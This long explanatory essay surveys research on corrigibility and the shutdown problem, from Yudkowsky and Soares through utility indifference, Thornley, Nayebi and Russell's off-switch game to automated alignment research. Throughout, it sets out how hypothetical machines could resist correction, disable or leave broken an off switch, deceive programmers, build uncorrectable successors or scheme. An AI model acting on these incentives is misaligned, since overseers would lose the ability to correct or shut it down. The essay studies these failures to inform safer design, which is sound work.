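In the 2013 paper that quotes Good without the proviso, Yudkowsky treated the intelligence explosion as a question about the return on reinvested intelligence. If each further gain takes exponentially more work, progress slows to almost nothing, and millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one such machine. If the return is similar to the world economy's, growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If it is much higher, the first machine to reinvest successfully could far outpace everyone else.

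One argument for a high return comes from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence may not become steeply harder to produce. Yudkowsky admits that this version is "incredibly oversimplified".

Yudkowsky thinks that if the return is high, plans to notice bad behaviour and restrain the machine would probably fail in the long run. The preferences of the first such machine could then largely determine the future.

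Yudkowsky's answer was Friendly AI, which has two parts. Programmers must be able to choose the machine's preferences and be confident that it will keep them as it improves itself. They must also get human values into those preferences. Yudkowsky thinks human values are too complex to compress into an instruction such as "just make humans happy". In 1959 Good had advised giving machines the aim of "serving human beings", but on Yudkowsky's view no phrase that short could be enough. Yudkowsky still thought Friendly AI possible "in principle and in difficult practice".

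A machine with exactly the right goals would not need to be docile, since it would do the right thing even if nobody could control it. But programmers seldom get anything complicated right the first time, and a machine with slightly wrong goals may stop them from correcting it.

### Why most goals resist change

Bostrom had argued that a machine would judge any new goal by its current one, even if it understood what its programmers meant. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to correction. A machine that has the wrong goal by mistake has a reason to prevent its programmers from changing that goal, and perhaps to let them believe that it already has the one they intended.

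A machine need not be malicious to resist having its goals changed. A father would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about his children, even if he knew he would be perfectly content afterward, and he could refuse without hating the chemist who offered it. Yudkowsky's own examples are a machine that wants to fill space with happy civilizations and one that wants to fill it with giant cheesecakes. Either machine would achieve more of what it wants with more matter and energy, and less if someone changed its goals.

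The argument covers most goals, but a machine whose goal included accepting correction would have no such reason to resist. Builders would have to include that deliberately, and Soares and colleagues explain why two obvious ways of doing so fail.

One proposed fix is to add a penalty for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. The machine would still benefit from avoiding correction, so it would have a reason to look for methods the penalty did not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

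The other is to make the machine uncertain about its goal. Suppose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no uncertainty about whether inner satisfaction is the right goal. Stuart Russell's proposals instead make the machine uncertain about what people prefer.

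### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other machines.

The duty to report broken safety measures comes closest to Good's proviso, because the machine has to tell people something they need to know to stay in control. It is a more modest duty, though, because the programmers have already designed the off switch and the machine only has to report when the switch stops working.

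To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues consider a machine with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
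5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second and third requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to the machine and shutting down is worth 4. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the machine can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of value. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average, while disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the machine disables it.

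In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had suggested making the machine indifferent to whether people stop it. In the example, its designers would add 6 to the value of shutting down. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the machine leaves the button alone, which is worth 10, rather than disabling it, which is still worth only 9.

The addition has to be exact. If the designers added 8, shutting down would be worth 12, and the machine would have a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. The right amount also changes with the machine's prospects. If it won a lottery that raised the value of running on to 30, the correction would have to rise to 26. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate it for every action *a* that the machine might take:

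*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*]

The first term is the value the machine expects under its normal goal if nobody presses the button. The second is the value it expects from the shutdown goal if somebody does. In the example, they are 10 and 4.

### What indifference leaves unsolved

The corrected machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But it will not give up any utility to keep the button working either. If the wire breaks and mending it would lower the machine's utility by 0.1, the machine leaves it broken. It also has no reason to tell anyone about the break if doing so would take a moment's work. It does not meet even the modest duty to report, so it falls far short of Good's proviso.

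The same flaw affects the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues imagine the machine writing software to run heavy equipment on a building site. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the machine loses 0.1 in value by making the equipment obey the button, and that a shutdown would be disastrous, with a value of −1,000, if the equipment ignored the button.

| Software | Value if nobody presses | Value of shutdown | Correction | Corrected value of shutdown |
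|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The machine chooses the software that ignores the button because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. If the first ultraintelligent machine designs the second, as Good expected, the property could be lost at the first step. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says the machine should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself, which the formula does not provide. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), likewise find that indifferent machines do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build other machines that nobody can correct.

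Indifference also gives the machine a reason to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching is worth 5 on average. The machine could also build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The corrected machine values each action by what it expects if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The machine acts as if shutting down after bad luck would stop the bad luck from happening, which breaks the third requirement.

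Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second problem. They were less hopeful about successors, because compensating the machine for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. They concluded that the problem was still wide open.

### Ignoring how long the run lasts

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the difficulty affects a wider class of machines than the 2015 paper covered. Under conditions that seem fairly innocuous, a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other. The more patient the machine is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Patience is useful for long projects, so there is a trade-off between making a machine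 useful and keeping it easy to shut down.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to avoid the problem by dropping one of the conditions, that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes. People often can't do this. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though he prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants machines to lack preferences in the same way between runs of different lengths. They would prefer some ten-day runs to other ten-day runs, but never a ten-day run to a five-day one.

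Thornley tests the idea on a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it allows a shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping after one step with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping after two steps with 3. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip for a run of either length but makes the longer run likely: it has a 10% chance of stopping after one step with none and a 90% chance of stopping after two with 2. An ordinary maximiser resists because resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. Thornley's machine compares only runs of the same length. It allows the shutdown because that gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short run and 3 instead of 2 in the long one.

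Yudkowsky warned that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Thornley replies that, in his scheme, people can still turn the machine off even if it has a terrible goal. They need to get only one simple property right at first, and can then retrain the machine as often as necessary.

The property has drawbacks. Thornley describes a machine that makes money for its user and can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can make another $100, but it steals anyway because it ignores how its actions affect how long it runs. Thornley answers that people can shut it down and train it to care about theft. The machine may also manage the news if it can easily commit itself in advance, though he expects this to be rare. He deals only with shutdown, not with the repairs and further corrections that Soares and colleagues also asked for.

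Some evidence suggests that people can train the property into machines. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) penalised simple game-playing agents for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In new mazes, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality between lengths. A language model choosing between written options scored 0.96. These tests show that the pattern can carry over to new cases, but neither the agents nor the language model faced a real shutdown.

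### Rewarding acceptance and ranking goals

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead starts by letting the machine refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to disable a correction button. The designers then score each action as if the machine had refused correction, and add a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose going straight to its target is worth 10 if it refuses correction, and a detour to disable the button first is worth 9. Under the new scoring, going straight there and accepting correction is worth 10 plus the bonus, so the machine does that. The machine must also choose each action only for that action's score, or it would protect its goal for the sake of later scores.

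Hudson shows that this works for nearly any goal without making the machine perform worse, and gives an extension to cover new machines it creates. If the extension works, it solves the problem of successors, which indifference could not solve. However, the scoring does not discourage the machine from blocking corrections when doing so has no downside for the machine, so builders must make sure that blocking always has one.

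In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in a class of situations where, among other things, the machine can tamper with its reward. Nayebi instead gives the machine five separate measures in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Because the order is strict, no amount of success at the task can make up for a lie. The proofs also cover successors, and they put an upper bound on the chance of failure when the machine has learned the measures only approximately.

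Of these proposals, Nayebi's is the closest to what Good asked for, because it requires the machine to be truthful as well as easy to stop. But a machine could meet these requirements and still not know how people should control its more powerful descendants. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever stop being corrigible after an attacker has modified it.

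*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. "Non-Archimedean" means that some things matter so much more than others that no amount of the lesser thing can outweigh them, as in Nayebi's ranking. There is still no agreed solution. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

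Each of these proposals describes a goal or a pattern of choice that would make a machine safe to correct. Builders would still have to instill it in the machine, which today they do by training.

### Does training produce docility?

Some researchers think training may produce a cooperative disposition without any special mathematics. *The Veto Variable* attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano the view that corrigibility could become a "stable attractor" if training rewarded deference and penalised avoiding shutdown. A fairly corrigible machine would then tend to stay that way, or become more so, as it grew more capable.

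The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting machines to resist shutdown depends on assumptions nobody has properly defended. Staying switched on may serve one of a machine's goals, but a machine can have many, and respect for people's wishes may be among them. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. Thornley's theorem shows what a machine prefers when nobody has made a request. An urgent request to shut down changes the situation, partly because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

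Thorstad also rejects a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that a machine is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. If so, good behaviour in training would be almost no evidence of good behaviour in new situations. But modern systems learn general concepts. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. It might likewise extend a lesson about respecting requests to new situations.

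He thinks the proposed fixes can also make machines less useful. A machine trained by Cullen and colleagues' method would delay its shutdown only half the time, even if a longer run let it achieve vastly more. That is a large loss if machines would have accepted shutdown anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the optimistic view in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine developers training a language model not to resist modification and then making it more intelligent. They think this behaviour would very likely disappear, even if most of the model's other early preferences survived. Almost all those other preferences would give the model a reason to protect its goals, and so would conflict with the trained behaviour.

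This is a good argument if training adds "don't resist" as a separate rule to goals that have nothing to do with people's wishes. A more intelligent machine would see more clearly how much the rule interfered with its goals. The argument is much weaker if training makes concern for people's wishes part of the goals themselves, because the machine would protect that concern along with its other goals. Yudkowsky's own reasoning about stable goals supports this.

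Thorstad's argument has the opposite weakness, because it shows only that a trained machine might care enough about people's wishes to accept shutdown, not that it will. His example of a dog is also an easy case, since the owner can pull the object out of the dog's mouth if it refuses to let go, whereas Good's proviso concerns a machine that nobody could force to obey.

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* disputes one of the book's central arguments. Carlsmith has been working out how people could influence AI systems' motives and options enough to use their labour, which may require less than giving them a complete set of human values.

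Raemon (2025), who worked on the book's website, recalls in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that MIRI made a concerted attempt to solve corrigibility and brought in some very able people. Their failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, at least in the form MIRI gave it. A commenter on the post objects that experiments which seemed to confirm the theory looked less convincing after follow-up work.

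Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, largely agrees with the book but thinks there may be a way around its objection to trained obedience. If other goals would undermine corrigibility, developers could try to make corrigibility the machine's only goal. He considers this risky and would rather people stopped the race to superintelligence. When he discussed the idea with Robert Wiblin in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested it.

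## What did Russell put in place of docility?

Stuart Russell agrees with Good that people must keep control of ultraintelligent machines, but in place of docility he proposes giving a machine the aim of satisfying human preferences while leaving it uncertain what those preferences are. If the proposal works, the machine will let people correct it because their corrections are evidence of what they want, so its designers won't have to add obedience as a separate trait.

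### Russell's reading of Good

Good said that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. In *Human Compatible*, Russell adds that such a machine would probably improve itself, because better hardware and software help with almost any goal. He also grants that the intelligence explosion might peter out.

After quoting the proviso, Russell turns to the intelligence explosion and does not discuss what "docile" means. He comes closest to a verdict on Good's condition later, when he says people should avoid having to work out how to control a highly intelligent machine that someone has handed them. In that situation, he writes, "we would be toast". He adds that a finished machine nobody understood might as well have come from outer space.

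On the strong reading of the proviso, people face almost exactly that task, but with the machine's help. Russell wants designers to work out how to make the machine helpful before it exists.

### Three principles

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build an optimising machine and give it an objective. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling it to fetch the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell replies that it could surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He concludes that the machine has to want to defer.

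He offers three principles, which he intends as guidance for researchers and not as laws for machines to follow:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell imagines someone watching two films, each showing in detail a life she might lead, and then saying which life she would prefer. The machine puts no value on its own survival, except where people would want it to survive.

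The first principle is close to the aim Good recommended in 1959, but the second is new. Williamson's humanoids have no doubt about what is good for people, so they ignore objections. A machine following Russell's principles would instead treat an objection as evidence that it had misunderstood.

The machine can learn from people's behaviour without imitating it. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. The machine should learn that he badly wants his children to do well, and look for a way to help them that harms nobody.

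A machine of this kind is docile in the old sense of "teachable", and Russell shows how the teaching could work with a game about paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55, but her robot, Robbie, doesn't know this. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would take that as a sign to make 90 staples, worth $49.50, instead of 50 of each, worth $50. She therefore makes one of each, which is worth 10 cents less but leads Robbie to make 50 of each, worth 50 cents more. Robbie doesn't learn her exact values, but he learns enough to make the choice she would have made.

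### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, puts the argument about deference into a simple model. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the person but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

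Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Its options are then worth the following on average:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting, if she never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits because the person will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

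The robot gains by waiting for the person's decision because that decision depends on what she wants. It has no such reason to accept a random shutdown. If lightning had a 40% chance of turning it off while it waited, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and it would do better to act at once. This benefit also distinguishes the approach from utility indifference, which gives a machine no positive reason to keep the switch working.

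The proof follows the same reasoning as the theorem that someone who can learn something for free before making a choice should never expect to do worse by learning it. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Good published a proof of this theorem in 1967, two years after the proviso, though others had proved similar results. Russell's replacement for docility therefore rests on an idea that Good worked on, but Good's 1965 paper does not use it to explain why a machine might be docile.

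### When people make mistakes

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action has a probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Waiting beats acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In other words, the robot prefers asking to acting only while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

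The table shows what happens if she errs 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 | Waits |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 | Waits |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Either |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 9.5 | Acts |

A robot that is certain of +10 gains nothing by waiting even if the person never errs, and loses if she might.

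Russell thinks a machine should defer less to people who make more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. Thorstad makes a similar allowance when he restates the shutdown problem, asking only that machines accept shutdown in particular circumstances. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether this behaviour of the approach is "a feature" or "a bug". It is plainly a feature in a car carrying a toddler, but an ultraintelligent machine might judge every adult to be as error-prone as a toddler and defer very little to anyone.

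The 2016 paper may understate the problem of human error. It models a fallible person as someone who errs mostly when little is at stake. People do take more care over buying a house than over buying lunch, but they also make terrible mistakes about wars and marriages, and a machine could fairly take those mistakes into account.

Neth shows that even a small chance of error can be enough to stop a machine from deferring to a person. In his example, a machine called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

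Rob still values information in this example. By Good's theorem, listening to Alice's answer would never make him worse off if he could then decide for himself. But deferring means doing what she says, which the theorem doesn't support, and he may expect to do better by ignoring her.

The threshold is so low partly because Rob can't do much harm, since the worst hotel is worth −10 to Alice and the best is worth 90. Suppose instead that an action has a 0.99 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.01 chance of being worth −10,000. The machine won't act at once, because doing so is worth about −90 on average. If the person errs less than about 9% of the time, it asks first, and otherwise it switches itself off. A machine that takes the possibility of disaster seriously is therefore cautious even when people are unreliable.

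But it has to recognise that possibility. Neth replies that selective deference works only if the machine starts with reasonable beliefs about what people want. Russell turned to uncertainty because nobody can write down human preferences correctly, but writing down the right initial beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. The objection is serious because Russell's approach would then move the original problem to another part of the design.

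Designers can't avoid this problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates waits more readily but is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Neth also questions whether machines would value learning. The theorem assumes that they maximise expected utility and are certain to revise their beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give special weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. In complicated cases, perfect belief revision also takes more computation than any realistic machine could do, so a machine that takes this limit into account might sometimes rationally refuse free information. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds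 to rules like these. The off-switch game is therefore better evidence about what designers should aim for than about how existing systems will behave.

### What happens when the machine has learned enough?

If a machine defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, its deference should fade as it learns. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

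Russell accepts that deference will fade, but argues that this won't matter if the machine initially assigns some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences. The machine will then become more accurate as it becomes more certain. By the time it stops deferring, it will do what she would have done, so she will never want to switch it off.

The machine may also become certain of something false if it ruled out a person's true preferences from the start. Suppose Robbie is sure that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but she really values it at 12. Robbie will eventually settle on 25 and stop asking her. Similarly, a machine that had never considered that people might care about the colour of the sky could turn it orange to improve the climate slightly.

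Russell's remedy is for Robbie never to rule out anything Harriet might care about. When she does something he can't explain, he should infer that she cares about something missing from his list and try to work out what it is. In 2019 Russell knew of no working machine that did this, though he thought existing ideas in machine learning covered it.

Even if the remedy works, the reassuring answer describes the machine at the end of learning, and it may stop deferring well before then. In the table, it stops once it is more than 95% confident. If that confidence is justified, the machine is then right more often than the person is. An overconfident machine would stop at the same level of confidence, and people would see the same behaviour from both.

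The machine may also be able to learn what a person wants without the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, the person's decision about whether to switch the robot off is its only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide whether to act. In 1982 Good hoped that a machine could infer ethics from the literature, which would be one such source.

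### A mistake in the machine's model

Researchers might also make a programming error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a machine a 10% chance of having a plus sign where its formula for human reward should have a minus. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. The faulty machine calculates its worth as 2 + 52θ.

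If θ is 1, she loses 50 from the action, so she tells the machine to shut down. The machine learns something about θ from her instruction but goes ahead anyway, because its formula values the action at either 2 or 54, and both are better than shutting down. This happens 5% of the time, so she loses 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 she can gain from the action at best.

The faulty machine is uncertain about what she wants, as Russell recommends, but this does not help because it is uncertain only about the value of θ and not about the formula. Carey, whose work MIRI supported, argues that people need an off switch mainly when something else has gone wrong, so the switch should work even if the rest of the program is wrong.

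Carey therefore compares this machine with one that has a built-in rule to shut down on command. With that rule, the person can average 0.9 from the game instead of a loss. The rule is a limited form of the obedience Russell hoped to do without, and it has the weakness Russell describes. If the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the button works, it takes it.

Russell's advice to rule nothing out answers part of this objection, because a machine that gave some probability to a minus sign could discover the error. But the code for considering that possibility might also be faulty, and Carey points out that no machine could reason about every possible world and every set of values. A later analysis, *Human Control*, proves that a machine of Russell's kind will shut down when it should if several conditions hold. Two of them, both hard to meet outside a laboratory, are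 that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows everything she has observed.

The two approaches could work together. Uncertainty would give a properly working machine a reason to accept correction, and a simple override might stop some malfunctioning machines.

### When the machine knows something people don't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption, and its results complicate the original conclusion.

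In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
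| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell whether its code is older or newer. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. She then knows that any code she is asked about is new, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses her half the time, even though its goals are exactly hers and she makes no mistakes.

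Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, or letting the assistant send her a few more messages, can make the assistant ask less often. If it can tell her everything it has observed, however, it can always defer to her without doing worse.

That result gives some support to Good's emphasis on a machine that will "tell us" things. In this model, a machine loses nothing by obeying people if it can inform them fully. But the model assumes that the assistant and the user share the same goal, so the assistant has no reason to lie, and that each can understand everything the other observes. An ultraintelligent machine might know far more than it could explain. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that knows everything the person knows, including what she wants, never needs to defer.

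Garber and colleagues argue that there can be reason to object even to a machine that bypasses people only when this gives them more of what they want. The numbers in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. For example, a user might want an assistant to ask before deleting anything, even if asking sometimes leads to a worse result.

### Whose preferences?

The off-switch game involves only one person, but Good's "us" refers to many people who want different things. Russell wants machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences, rather than have designers choose one set of values for everybody. He notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. For now, he gives everyone's preferences equal weight, a simple rule he compares to early utilitarianism.

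Giving everyone's preferences equal weight makes it unclear who should hold the off switch. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Ann and −6 to Ben. Ben would stop it, although the total is +4. Ann would allow it even if it were worth −15 to Ben, which would make the total −5. If the machine is built to maximize the total and has already predicted Ben's objection, the objection gives it no new information. Deferring to him yields 0 and acting yields 4, so the machine has an incentive to disable his switch.

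A vote would not solve the problem. If 60 people each gain 1 from an action and 40 each lose 2, a majority will approve it even though it lowers the total by 20. A machine sure of those numbers would have a reason to overrule the majority too. Russell's machine can be relied on to defer only if the person it defers to makes decisions that reliably promote what it is trying to maximise, and when people disagree, there may be no such person.

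The machine would also need a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Behaviour is a poor guide to this, since people who knew how the machine worked could exaggerate how much they cared. Russell also raises the problem of people not yet born, whose preferences may matter a great deal but who can't show them through behaviour.

A machine could also help change people's preferences. Russell argues that social media algorithms have already learned to make users more predictable, because predictable people are easier to sell to. A machine that aimed to satisfy preferences might likewise give people simpler ones, because those are easier to satisfy. Neth observes that an off switch would not solve this problem, since people whose preferences the machine had changed might see no reason to use it.

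## Can people ask the machine how to control it?

AI companies now plan to use AI systems for much of the research on making AI safe. This approach, called automated alignment research, is the current plan closest to Good's idea that the machine should tell people how to control it. As in his 1982 idea, people would build the machine first and ask it afterwards. But Good's machine would advise people on how to control that same machine, whereas the companies mostly want one machine to help make the next one safe.

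### OpenAI's plan of 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team that had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The company admitted that it had no way to steer or control such a system. Existing training methods relied on people to judge what an AI did, and people would not be able to judge one much more intelligent than themselves.

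The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. It would then use this researcher, run on vast amounts of computing power, to align stronger systems step by step. To make sure the first automated researcher was safe, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems and to search for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it had been solved.

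OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on the problem. In May 2024 it disbanded the team and said that the work would become part of its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised computing power and repeatedly turned down requests for chips. The team ended before anyone could find out whether its plan would work.

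### What the companies say now

Researchers kept pursuing the idea after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and set out the reasoning in *Alignment is not solved*, a post on his blog. He accepts that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but thinks people do not have to do it directly. In his view, they only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that automating this research was becoming more important as AI began to build itself, so that safety work could keep pace.

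OpenAI is aiming for a more general researcher. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. In a 2026 statement, OpenAI listed an automated AI researcher among its three main goals and called for an international organisation that could help slow AI development when safety needed time to catch up.

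A machine that can do general research could make AI more capable as well as safer. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while keeping those systems aligned. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents.

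Neither OpenAI's 2023 announcement nor Anthropic's report on its first experiment with automated alignment researchers cites Good. Fortune's article uses the term "intelligence explosion", but the term is now so common that its use doesn't show that the writer had read the proviso. These sources give no evidence that Good influenced the plan. Anyone who expected AI to automate most research could have independently thought of automating safety research too.

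### Why the plan looks circular

People who ask a machine how to control it need a reason to believe its answer. If they already know the machine is honest and competent, they have solved much of the control problem. Otherwise, a convincing answer could come from a docile machine, a mistaken one or one preparing a treacherous turn.

People can escape this circle if they can check the machine's advice, because they can then use the advice without trusting the machine. Bostrom made this point about oracles.

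Yudkowsky and Soares think people could check very little of what the machine proposed. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book, argues that solving alignment would take a far better understanding of intelligence than scientists have reached in seventy years. A machine that could do this could also strategize and deceive, and researchers would be very unlikely to tell its honest solutions from traps. Catching it in a bad proposal would not make it produce good ones. If developers kept asking for new proposals, they could end up with one so complicated that they missed its flaw.

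This could happen even if the machine never lied. Suppose it makes 1,000 proposals, of which only 10 are sound, and reviewers approve all 10 and reject 95% of the flawed ones. They will still approve about 50 flawed proposals, so an approved proposal is about five times as likely to be flawed as sound.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a young AI that regularly tells its operators that it will betray them when it matures. The operators blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying so. The machine is docile by Good's standard at first, because it volunteers what people need to know to keep control, but the training removes this useful form of docility.

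### Starting with a weaker machine

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since moved from the funder Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, defended the plan in two essays in 2025. He first argued that people should direct advanced AI systems to work on safety research. Otherwise, AI might speed up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depended on slow, scarce human labour.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith then asked how capable the first automated researcher would have to be. Following Leike, he used the term "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. (An MVP, or "minimum viable product", is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.) An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and may be easier. People might therefore be able to build the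 MVP even if they would need its help to build the superintelligence.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how such a plan might continue. People first confirm that an initial system, Agent 0, is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They then work with Agent 0 to align a slightly more capable Agent 1 and estimate the chance that Agent 1 is scheming. If the chance is low enough, they use Agent 1 to help align Agent 2, and so on, with the agents doing more of the research at each step.

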